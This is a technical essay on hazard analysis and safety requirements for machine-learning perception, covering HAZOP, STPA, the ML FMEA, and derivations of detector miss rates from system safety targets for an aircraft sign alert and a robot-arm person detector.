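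A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways a system could deviate from its intended design or operation, on the theory that such deviations cause risk events (*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, 2021). A group of specialists combines guide words such as "no", "less" and "late" with each quantity in the system. For the camera, "no" could mean that the network reports nobody, "part of" that it reports only the worker's legs and misjudges the distance, and "late" that image processing falls behind. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the results depend heavily on the analysts' skill and that the number of combinations can grow very quickly.

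In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) extend HAZOP to the development of the model. They analyse a self-docking underwater vehicle at three levels, which are the whole system, the model's life cycle and the inside of the network. At system level, "no action" in the data flow from the camera can cause an erratic trajectory, and one remedy is acoustic guidance. In the life cycle, "wrong label" can cause low prediction accuracy, and the remedies include checking the labels. The new guide words include "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered, and "incapable", for data that nobody can label.

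The case study shows how to fill in the tables, but "low prediction accuracy" doesn't identify which predictions are dangerous. Qi and colleagues also connect the levels by matching guide words, which they acknowledge is a weakness because two experts may choose different words for the same cause.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to prevent and examines how the system controls the process that could cause them. Analysts draw the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive, then look for unsafe control actions. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller; the command; whether the command is given, missing or badly timed; the context; and the resulting hazard. For the robot, one entry could read: "The controller ends the stop command too soon while a worker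 is kneeling beside the arm, so the arm moves with the worker within reach."

The analysts then ask how this could happen. The controller may follow its program correctly and still restart the arm because the network has given it wrong information about the workshop. STPA can also cover people's actions, such as a supervisor shrinking the monitored area after complaints about unnecessary stops.

STPA suits the written definition best because its entries already contain the context and timing. FMEA and HAZOP help trace the model outputs and development mistakes behind each entry. The textbook chapter *Safety* explains that teams can alternate between working forward from possible mistakes and backward from hazards, but that no method guarantees they will find every hazard.

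### Torc's ML FMEA

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues adapt a form of FMEA that manufacturers use for production processes. The method, presented in 2025, treats model development as a production line and the trained model as its product, so teams look for mistakes at each of 11 development steps. Five of its six developers work at Torc Robotics, an autonomous-vehicle company, and the other works at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company.

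| Pipeline step | Sample failure | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Wrong priorities lead to a biased model | Ask people who know the field of use |
| 2. Collect data | The data are incomplete | Sample varied situations, including rare events |
| 3. Ingest data | Data from different sensors are out of step | Add timestamps and compare the sensors |
| 4. Validate data | Anomalies go undetected | Check automatically for outliers, gaps and duplicates |
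| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Use standard cleaning procedures |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely or too loosely | Compare results across different subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | The tuned model does poorly on new data | Evaluate it on a separate validation set |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single metric | Use several metrics |
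| 9. Deploy model | The team can't undo a bad release | Prepare a return to a known version |
| 10. Validate model | The test data depend on the training data | Collect an independent data set |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift and set safety performance indicators |

The template is a spreadsheet that safety staff should recognise, because it keeps the usual FMEA columns for severity, occurrence, detection, recommended actions and owner. Schmitt and colleagues changed four other columns to cover the pipeline step, the model's failure mode, the possible causes in the pipeline, and the current best practice or process control. They pre-filled these with examples. In the preprocessing step, the guide word "missing" leads to insufficient preprocessing as the failure mode, poor handling of missing values as the cause, and standard cleaning procedures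 as the control.

Some of the template's pairings of causes and controls are weak. Theaim of automating the creation of input features is to address incorrect data scaling, but automation can repeat a scaling mistake. The suggested control for inadequate features is to document all transformations, but this only makes poor features easier to trace. A team should therefore treat the entries as prompts and check whether each control would prevent or reveal its paired cause.

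In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Schmitt said that developers and safety assessors often misunderstand each other because they have different backgrounds and vocabularies. The template is meant to give them a common language. Teams take severity scores from the FMEA of the whole system and feed occurrence scores from the pipeline back into it. In the robot project, the safety engineer would supply the severity of missing a crouching worker, and the machine-learning team would estimate how likely it is that nobody requested images of crouching people.

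The presenters also explained how the method could improve a diagnosis. After finding a triggering condition, analysts often recommend more training data. But the team may already have the right images, and the cause may be that annotators consistently mislabelled them. If annotators had repeatedly not drawn boxes around kneeling workers, more images labelled the same way would reinforce the error.

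Torc stresses that the ML FMEA doesn't replace the formal hazard and risk analysis and isn't a complete safety tool. Schmitt and colleagues had no worked project to report when they published the method, but by the time of the presentation Torc had been trying it on a model for several months. The argument for the ML FMEA is therefore that it resembles an established method. No one yet knows how many dangerous errors it would find that a team would otherwise overlook.

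### How machine-learning practitioners responded

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies between June and August 2022. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. The interviewer introduced FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with a new surgical technique. Each introduction took about five minutes, and a ten-minute discussion followed.

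The participants strongly agreed that both methods offered a useful structure, and many wanted to use them earlier in development. They could name failure modes but doubted they could find them all. Several found it hard to divide a large model into functions, because its abilities have no clear boundaries inside the network. One researcher said people often can't tell whether a future risk is 10% or 90% likely, which makes the risk hard to score.

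FMEA seemed more familiar to participants but largely left out the setting in which people would use the model. STPA covered that setting better, but participants expected it to require more training and more coordination between teams. A product manager thought both methods were so far from the company's engineering culture that the company would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Another participant observed that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. Safety engineers and model developers who work together on a project have a similar difference in outlook.

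These are first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, most of them at large multinational companies in North America. The interviews dealt with social and ethical risks such as discrimination, so they don't show how well the developers of a person detector would work with functional safety staff. In a smaller study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine-learning systems.

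After earlier work had gathered opinions, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) ran a trial. In *Beyond the ML Model*, they applied FMEA and STPA to the data processing, integration and use of a text-to-image system, and found possible failures and hazards without detailed knowledge of the model. Each of the six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, not counting the workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight specialists that supplied the information. That is modest for a safety project, though a full analysis would take longer.

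In 2024, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin controller and text-to-image systems. The basic steps worked for all three but needed adaptation, because a simple linear model, a learning controller and a generative model differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. The researchers carried out the analyses themselves. No one has yet tested whether a machine-learning team and a safety team would agree more often after using the method.

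### Words with two meanings

Even after a team has chosen a method, its members can interpret the same written definition differently. Five words are especially likely to cause these misunderstandings.

| Word | Usual meaning in machine learning | Usual meaning in safety engineering | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | A wrong answer on one example, or a poor result overall | The loss of a required function, or a malfunction | "Missed image" or "arm did not stop in time" |
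| Accuracy | The share of answers that are right | How close a measurement is to the true value | "Share of correct images" or "distance error in centimetres" |
| Confidence | The score that a detector attaches to an output | How strongly the evidence supports a safety claim | "Detector score" or "statistical confidence level" |
| Validation | Comparing versions of a model during development | Checking that the finished system is safe in its intended use | "Model selection" or "system validation" |
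| Robustness | The same output after small changes to the input | Safe operation despite faults, disturbances or misuse | The specific disturbance and the required response |

The two meanings of "failure" affect which standard applies to a car. When a network overlooks someone because of a gap in its training, the error is a functional insufficiency, not a malfunction. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) places functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. An engineer could therefore truthfully report "no failures" after a test in which the network missed many people.

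Reliable detector scores are not enough to show that a system is safe, because a worker whom the network misses has no box and therefore no score. Burton explains that if scores are reliable, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. In the mathematics of learning, "accuracy" describes how far a measured error may lie from the true one, and "confidence" describes how likely a larger gap is. Pai calls these "tolerance" and "probabilistic upper bound" to avoid confusion with aircraft certification.

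"Validation" has several meanings even within the ML FMEA. Step 4 validates data, step 7 uses a validation set to tune the model, and step 10 validates the finished model on new data. A safety engineer who hears that "validation is complete" should ask which of these the team means.

"Robustness" can be the most misleading of the five. The chapter *Safety* formally defines a model *f* as robust around an input *x* if *f(x′) = f(x)* for every input *x′* within a chosen small distance of *x*. This definition doesn't require the answer to be right, so a program that reports "nobody" for every image is perfectly robust. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) instead uses the word for a training method that produces similar models from similar data.

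### Why a systematic error can have a probability

A network that no longer learns after training is a fixed function. As Pai explains, it returns the same answer for exactly the same image, so its errors are systematic. In practice, no two camera images are identical, but types of situation recur. The network may detect the worker in some images of the same type of situation and not in others.

The situations vary, however, and some are more common than others. Pai therefore defines a model's probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

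P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The robot teams can apply the formula to whole approaches instead of single images, setting e(x) to 1 when an approach meets their definition of a dangerous failure.

Suppose the network misses everyone who approaches in a crouch under evening lighting and detects everyone else. If people crouch in 2% of approaches, and half of these take place in the evening, the probability of a dangerous failure is 1% averaged over all approaches, but 100% for a worker who crouches in the evening. If the factory then moves a parts bin to the floor and people crouch in 10% of approaches, half of them still in the evening, the average rises to 5%, although nobody has changed the network.

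Experts describe these errors differently. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats all machine-learned models as inherently stochastic and therefore subject to random errors. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* instead classes biased data sets and fragile models as systematic errors, much like ordinary software bugs. The two views can be reconciled because chance affects which examples the team collects for training and which situations arise later in the workshop, while the network itself stays the same from one shift to the next.

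According to *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, engineers must therefore reserve part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for the AI. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the computer running the model can fail too. It suggests that engineers might treat a learned model like hardware, whose probability of failure varies with temperature. The comparison helps because evening light can affect the network much as heat affects a chip. But unlike two identical chips, which usually wear out at different times, two copies of the network will miss the same worker at the same moment.

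The accuracy of the probability also depends on how well the team knows how often each situation occurs. Burton notes that nobody can describe this distribution perfectly for a complex setting, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. In the workshop example, a team that recorded people only during the day shift would measure a failure probability of zero.

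## Deriving model requirements from a system safety target

Once both teams agree on what counts as a dangerous failure, they need a numerical limit for it. The safety target covers the whole machine, so someone has to decide the network's share of it, and then the per-image miss rate that keeps the network within that share. Pai does this calculation for the aircraft system that warns pilots about No Entry signs, and knows of no earlier work that systematically connects system safety to model performance. Research on pedestrian detection in cars had given example thresholds, but with little explanation of how they followed from a safety target.

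### From a missed sign to 2 in 10,000

An aircraft that passes a No Entry sign may enter a taxiway against the permitted direction or roll onto a road meant for cars. Pilots look for the signs themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore classes a failure of the alert as minor, meaning that it slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload. US Federal Aviation Administration guidance allows a minor failure condition an average probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out. If the aircraft relied on it, a missed sign could have worse effects, and the safety engineers would have to set a stricter target.

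Safety engineers divide a target with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the failure at the top and branches down into the events that could cause it. They give each event a probability budget. If any one of several independent events is enough to cause the failure, their small probabilities roughly add up, and the sum must stay within the target. In the fault tree from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), the budget for missed signs is 4 in 10,000 per flight.

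That budget is then halved, on the assumption that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs. The figures are consistent with taking a tenth of the hourly target, or 1 in 10,000, multiplying it by four hours to get 4 in 10,000 per flight, and dividing by two to get 2 in 10,000 per sign. Pai, however, states the result per taxi operation. Teams should specify the unit for each failure rate, because a network that fails on 2 in 10,000 signs fails on about 10 in 10,000 taxi operations if each operation passes five signs.

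Aviation normally keeps such budgets for hardware. Software instead receives a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be. Pai gives the network's insufficient performance its own probability in the tree, alongside random hardware failures, but still leaves out logic errors in conventional software. The design has only one channel, so a failure anywhere between the camera and the alert makes the whole function fail. A second, independent way of detecting signs would allow a larger budget for the network.

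### A lost alert and a missing alert

Pai found that the 2024 analysis wrongly classed missing alerts as lost ones, as if the equipment had stopped working. Dmitriev and colleagues had given loss and malfunction of the alert the same severity and target.

In the corrected tree, a missing alert can come from the cockpit's warning system, the controller that decides whether to send an alert, or the machine-learning component that feeds the controller.

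Pai keeps the earlier budgets to let readers compare the two analyses, so the correction doesn't change the figure of 2 in 10,000. It does affect what the engineers should do about the failure, because a spare computer protects against a lost alert but not against a missing one if both computers run the same network.

### From one taxi operation to one image

The speed, braking and reaction times leave 1.2 seconds for detection, during which the network processes 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, consecutive or not. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more.

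In the 2024 design, this confirmation rule belonged to the braking controller. Pai moves it into the machine-learning component, which then has a single probability budget covering the network and the rule. That is sensible because neither alone determines whether the pilot gets an alert. The move also means a software engineer can't change the rule without asking the machine-learning team.

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the 12 images are independent, which Pai assumes for setting the requirement but not for verifying it, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

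P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

Here i is the number of misses, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images they fall in. With p = 0.1, the terms are as follows.

| Misses in 12 images | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ | 0.0000032 |
| 9 to 12 | Sum of four smaller terms | 0.0000002 |
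| 7 or more | | 0.0000502 |

Pai sets the requirement at a miss rate, p, of 0.1. At that rate, the system would fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the target allows. The failure probability reaches the target limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. The margin is only 2.4 percentage points of recall, but an increase of that size in the miss rate makes failure four times as likely, because the largest term in the probability contains p to the seventh power.

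Pai turns the result into a set of requirements, of which these are the most important:

- The system fails to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.
- The software confirms a sign whenever at least six of the 12 images contain a detection.
- The network misses the sign in at most 10% of images, so its recall on the test images is at least 0.9.
- The network's true error rate on new images is at most 0.124.
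- The share of misses in a window does not exceed 0.187.

The last figure is the expected number of misses in 12 images (1.2) plus one standard deviation (1.04), divided by 12. It works better as a warning level than as a pass mark. A network with a miss rate of exactly 10% would have three or more misses, and so exceed the limit, in about 11% of windows, although the system would still confirm the sign in nearly all of them.

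The first requirement has to stay in the test plan even if the network passes the third. A network that detected nine signs perfectly and never detected the tenth would also have a recall of 0.9 if every sign appeared in the same number of images.

### Checking the 2024 figures

Dmitriev and colleagues required only five detections in 12 images and allowed a miss probability of up to 0.19 per image. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each event is rare. Neither condition holds with 12 images and a miss probability of almost one in five. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that the binomial distribution is more precise but justify their choices only weakly.

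With five detections required, the system fails if it misses eight or more times. For p = 0.19, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4 in 10,000, which is twice the limit and happens to equal the budget per flight before it was halved. Meeting the limit would require a miss probability of about 0.172, which raises the required recall from 81% to 82.8%. This difference of less than two percentage points determines whether the system meets its target, though a machine-learning team choosing between two detectors might treat it as unimportant.

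The 2025 figures also need a small correction. Pai reads the candidate range for the miss probability from a chart, as about 0.087 with a seven-detection rule to 0.177 with a five-detection rule. The exact limits from the formula are 0.083 and 0.172. A network at either end of the published range would fail on about 2.5 signs in 10,000. The chosen combination of six detections and a miss probability of 0.1 is well inside the limit, but teams should calculate such values instead of reading them off a curve.

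### What each discipline has to supply

No single team could have produced the figure of 0.1. The table lists the inputs and who would usually know them in an aircraft project.

| Input | Value | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted failure probability | 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation | Safety engineers |
| Highest taxiing speed | 30 knots | Flight operations staff |
| Strongest braking | 6 m/s² | Brake engineers |
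| Pilot's reaction time | 3 seconds | Human-factors specialists |
| Greatest distance at which detection is required | 85 metres | System engineers, with the machine-learning team |
| Processing rate | About 10 images a second | Computing engineers, with the machine-learning team |
| Confirmation rule | 6 detections in 12 images | Software engineers, with both teams |
| Achievable miss rate | To be found in a pilot test | Machine-learning team |

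Some inputs affect the maximum permitted miss rate much more than others. If the safety engineers halved the permitted failure probability to 1 in 10,000, the maximum would fall only from 12.4% to about 11.1%. But if pilots took 3.5 seconds to react, the aircraft would travel almost eight metres further before braking, and only 0.7 seconds would remain for detection, enough for seven images. The network could then miss at most 5% of images if the rule required four detections in seven, or about 10% if it required three.

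Half a second of reaction time can therefore matter more to the machine-learning team than a factor of two in the safety target. The human-factors specialist may never have met that team and may not know that it uses the figure this way. A limit on taxiing speed would allow more time for detection. At 25 knots, the aircraft needs less distance for reaction and braking, which leaves about 2.5 seconds, or 25 images, to detect the hazard.

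### How the confirmation rule moves the burden

The confirmation rule determines how good the network has to be. If one detection in 12 images were enough, the network could miss the sign in almost half of the images and still meet the target. If all 12 detections were required, it could miss the sign in only about one image in 60,000.

A lenient rule produces more false positives, which Pai's calculation omits because it covers only situations in which a sign is present. Pai leaves false positives to future work and says that the current requirements are too optimistic without them. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often they would occur. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none, again independently from one image to the next.

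| Detections required in 12 images | Highest permitted miss rate | Lowest permitted recall | False confirmations per million windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 51% | About 460,000 |
| 5 | 17.2% | 82.8% | 184 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 87.6% | 11 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.0017% | 99.998% | Practically none |

Ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 separate windows of 1.2 seconds. If an alert required five detections, the crew would get a false alert in about one of every 11 taxi operations. Requiring six would reduce that to one in 180, and requiring seven to about one in 4,000. Pilots who get a false alert every few days may stop reacting to real ones.

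Since missing and unnecessary alerts are both malfunctions in the corrected fault tree, the teams also have to divide the component's failure budget between them. If each kind of malfunction is allowed in 1 in 10,000 taxi operations, and the rule stays at six in 12, the network may miss a sign in at most 11.1% of images and wrongly report one in at most about 2.5%. The machine-learning team has to meet both limits with the same confidence threshold on the detector.

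The same steps work for the robot camera. Suppose the safety function has to reach SIL 2, with fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and the safety engineer allocates half of that failure rate to the network. If people approach the arm ten times an hour, the network may fail on at most 5 approaches in 100 million. A failure takes eight misses in a row, so if p is the probability of a single miss, p⁸ can be at most 0.00000005 and p at most about 0.122.

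The required recall is therefore about 88%, almost the same as for the aircraft, although the permitted failure probability per demand is 4,000 times smaller. This recall is enough because a single detection stops the robot, but the calculation does not hold for a worker whom the network misses in every image, such as the one who crouches. A single false detection also stops the robot. The camera takes 288,000 images in an eight-hour shift, so if the workshop accepts one needless stop per shift, the network may report a nonexistent person in only one of those images. This limit could well be harder to meet than the recall requirement.

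### Whether a threshold can be fixed at the outset

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS doubt that teams can derive such thresholds before development begins. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, they describe a system much like the workshop camera. Their system stops a robot arm when a person comes near but lets it continue when a driverless transport vehicle passes. They consider it infeasible to write a complete specification at the start, and impossible to derive definite safety requirements for the model's performance.

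Their reason is that people use machine learning mainly where nobody can write an exact specification. No engineer can list every feature that identifies a human being in an image, so a team starts with an incomplete understanding of its task. They therefore follow the iterative life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800. The team writes provisional requirements, collects data, chooses and trains algorithms, measures the results and deals with the weaknesses it finds. It repeats these steps until it has enough evidence for a safety argument.

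Pai works in the opposite direction, from the safety target down to a recall of 0.9, and needs no trained model. The two positions are compatible, because Kurzidem and colleagues also start from a fixed target. A risk assessment led them to require that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. From this they derived a "sufficiently low" rate of false negatives within the ODD, which they defined, using performance level b of ISO 13849-1, as fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. They left open only how the model and the software around it would reach that figure.

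They then measured a detector on 2,520 images that included people who were partly hidden or fully covered by clothing. It missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or about 25%. To close the gap, they proposed combining results from successive images. The probability of nine misses in a row is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million, which is below 1 in 100,000. They note that this calculation is valid only if the images are statistically independent. Their examples of missed people include one tying a shoe, who may stay in the same position and be missed in several successive images.

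The calculation omits a step that the top-down method would have required, which is converting the probability of failure into an hourly rate. Four in a million is the probability for one group of nine images, whereas the target is a rate per hour. If ten people an hour approach the arm, and each approach gives the system one group of images, the rate is 4 in 100,000 per hour, four times the limit. To meet the target, the system would need 11 images per group instead of nine.

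Those images also have to fit into the time available, and in the workshop example only eight do. An iterative team that needed 11 would have to improve the network, slow the arm down or detect people from further away. It can calculate this before training anything if the safety engineer has supplied the stopping time and the number of approaches.

The top-down method also requires iteration. The safety target permits many combinations, from one detection in 12 with a poor network to 12 in 12 with a nearly perfect one. Anyone who chooses six detections and a 10% miss rate is assuming that the machine-learning team can reach 90% recall, which only a pilot test can confirm. Pai also assumes that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for a No Entry sign and that the camera is stable and well calibrated. If the project drops any of these assumptions, someone has to repeat the calculation.

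Both approaches also depend on the ODD. Kurzidem and colleagues extend their ODD when they discover that a condition they had thought irrelevant affects the detector. Pai argues that if a model fails on disturbed or unusual images, the underlying fault is that the ODD was inadequately defined, and proposes giving such failures their own share of the permitted error rate. When a team adds crouching people to the ODD, "recall of at least 0.9" becomes a different and probably harder requirement, although its wording is the same.

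The two approaches are therefore compatible if the teams treat the model threshold as conditional. For the aircraft, they would state that the network may miss at most 12.4% of images if the aircraft taxis at no more than 30 knots, the pilot reacts within three seconds and the software confirms a sign after six detections in 12. The teams can write this before they have a model. In each iteration, they may change one of the conditions and recalculate the threshold without changing the safety target. Kurzidem and colleagues make such changes by using three cameras with different views and adding a motion detector that doesn't rely on learning. If the motion detector reliably caught nine out of ten approaches that the network failed to notice, the network could fail ten times as often.

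A difference remains over what happens when a model can't meet its requirement. Kurzidem and colleagues allow a team to renegotiate the requirement with regard to the use case if it has found no suitable remedy. With a fixed safety target, the team can relax the requirement only if a change elsewhere in the system or its use compensates. Pai's calculation makes this easy to check, because raising the permitted miss rate pushes the failure probability above the target unless another condition also changes.

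### Numerical targets in coming standards

The aviation and car industries are both working on documents that could make this kind of derivation routine. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and its American counterpart SAE International are writing the aviation document together. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. Their joint committee, made up of EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34, has existed since 2019, and Pai's work has informed its discussions.

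The schedule has slipped. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. The supporting information and the report on use cases, where worked examples would naturally appear, have a target date of 30 June 2027.

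The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled data and don't change after training. It will also exclude airborne functions that need a development assurance level stricter than C, the middle of five levels. The airport-sign alert, with its minor severity, should fall within these limits.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the document takes a performance-based approach because safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The same presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The two statements are consistent if "correct" means that the model meets its thresholds. But engineers trained on conventional software could take "correct" to mean that the model makes no errors, which would rule out a permitted miss rate.

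Requirements for performance and data will come from the system level, as they do in Pai's method. But EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a process standard, so projects should expect it to govern how they work and should not wait for it to supply a recall figure. In response to the EU's AI Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Pai notes that EASA's 2024 concept paper had already proposed relating the safety targets for aircraft systems to the performance metrics of learned models.

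A project to write an international standard for automotive AI safety, announced in September 2026, starts from a numerical limit on failures. According to the news report *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), experts from China and the United States are jointly leading the work, with participants from countries including Germany, France and Japan. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, called the failure rate one of the most important measures for automated driving and put the limit at one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Developers would have to divide this limit among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

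A limit of one incident per 10,000 hours is hard to judge without a definition of "incident". If it means a dangerous failure, the limit is ten times the highest rate that IEC 61508 allows at SIL 1, its lowest level. Someone who drives for an hour a day would experience one in about 27 years, but a fleet of 4,488 robotaxis, the number that Waymo recalled in November, would have more than five a day if each car drove for 12 hours. If needless stops and requests for help from a remote operator also count as incidents, the limit is much less alarming, but it isn't a safety target.

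How the limit is divided among scenarios matters as much as the total. Suppose a carmaker allots a tenth of the limit, or one per 100,000 hours, to missed pedestrians in the city and the same to missed pedestrians on motorways. If a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every ten hours in the city, the system may miss one in 10,000 of them. If this happens once every 1,000 hours on a motorway, the system may miss one in 100. Pedestrians hit at motorway speed are more likely to die, so an equal division by hours would protect them least where a collision is most dangerous. Safety engineers would have to weight each share by severity before giving the machine-learning team any threshold.

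The announcement gives neither a document number nor the name of the international standards body. ISO registered its planned successor to PAS 8800 a month later. According to ISS's *ISO/AWI 8800-1*, a Serbian standards institute record, the new series deals with undesired safety-related behaviour of vehicles due to AI errors. Its subject and timing are close to those of the Chinese-led project, but the record doesn't mention that project or its figure. In June 2026, the working group behind PAS 8800 also began a technical report on how to apply that document, listed as DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Until one of these projects publishes a definition and a method of allocation, a carmaker can use one failure per 10,000 hours as a starting point for discussion but can't derive a model requirement from it.

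## Choosing metrics that show dangerous errors

The requirements for the robot camera and the airport signs limit misses and false alarms at the setting the machine uses. Machine-learning teams more often describe a detector with one overall score, usually mean average precision (mAP). In January 2025, BSI, the British standards body, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example of how developers can apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a car that recognises traffic signs with a camera. The example turns three safety requirements into a single limit on mAP.

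### From three stop-sign requirements to one score

The safety analysis in the example starts with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. It then considers how many signs the car passes, how many images the camera takes of each one, how fast the car travels and how well it brakes. This leads to three requirements for the learned component:

- It detects stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
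- Where no stop sign exists, it does not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement could mean either that the component must report nothing in more than 99% of the frames without a sign, or that it must not report a nonexistent sign with a confidence above 99%. Under that last reading, a detector could report a nonexistent sign in every frame at 98% confidence and still meet the requirement. The first reading is more plausible, but at ten frames a second it still allows a false detection about every ten seconds, so other software has to filter the results before the car brakes.

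Hawkins then sets one performance requirement for the model, an mAP of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs, because mAP combines recall, precision and bounding-box accuracy. A further requirement applies the same minimum to a list of weather and lighting conditions.

To calculate mAP, the team first compares each predicted box with the labelled box around a real sign. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If it exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5, the detection counts as correct. Average precision (AP) is then the area under the curve of precision P against recall R as the team lowers the confidence threshold:

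AP = ∫ P(R) dR, from R = 0 to R = 1

*One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) explains that one common version also averages over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95. A requirement therefore has to specify the version and the IoU limit, and Hawkins's specifies neither.

Because mAP averages AP over the object classes, it also depends on which classes are included. The data set in the example has 43 sign classes. A detector with an AP of 0.93 for 42 of them and zero for stop signs would still have an mAP of 0.91. Hawkins avoids this problem by applying the limit to stop signs alone.

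### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose a test set has 100 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without. Detector A's 90 most confident boxes are all correct, but it never finds the other ten signs. Its AP is 90 × 1 / 100 = 0.90. Detector B's 80 most confident boxes are correct, the next 90 are false alarms, and the 20 after that find the remaining signs. Precision over those last 20 boxes is about 0.5, so its AP is (80 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 100, which is also 0.90.

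| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Signs missed at a strict confidence threshold | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms at that threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Signs missed at a lenient threshold | 10 | 0 |
| False alarms at that threshold | 0 | 90 |

With the lenient threshold, Detector B raises false alarms in 9% of the empty frames, far above the 1% limit. So the car has to use the strict threshold, where B misses twice as many signs as A. Both detectors pass the mAP requirement but find the sign in fewer than 95% of frames.

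*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) compares a more extreme pair of detectors. One finds only half the objects but raises no false alarms, while the other finds many more objects but raises many false alarms. Both have an AP of 0.5. Oksuz and colleagues add a third detector whose boxes fit the objects less well, and its AP is also 0.5.

### Whether the score can stand in for the requirements

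Kurzidem and colleagues, who worked on detecting people near a robot arm, call mAP unsuitable because it obscures safety-critical errors. They warn that a model with a high mAP may still make systematic errors, and they prefer metrics that follow from the safety requirements, such as the absolute numbers of misses and false alarms. They therefore judged their own detector by its miss rate. A count of misses is easier to relate to a safety target than mAP, but it can also hide systematic errors.

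Hawkins anticipates part of this criticism. The team has to justify that its mAP limit satisfies all three safety requirements. It then has to choose, from the models that pass, the one with the best balance of misses and false alarms, considering how each error affects the car. The two sides therefore agree on which errors matter but disagree on whether a single number can serve as the requirement.

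The 100-sign test set shows how hard the justification would be. Suppose a detector finds 94 signs, then raises 11 false alarms, one more than the limit allows, and then finds the last six signs. This detector narrowly fails, yet its AP is about 0.994. The minimum AP would have to be higher than that to guarantee that a detector meets both the 95% requirement and the 1% limit. But such a minimum would reject a detector that finds 95 signs, misses five and never raises a false alarm, which meets both requirements with an AP of 0.95.

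For the position requirement, Hawkins asks the team to show that a box whose IoU is too low also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But safety depends on the converse, that every box which breaks the limit has an IoU too low to count as correct.

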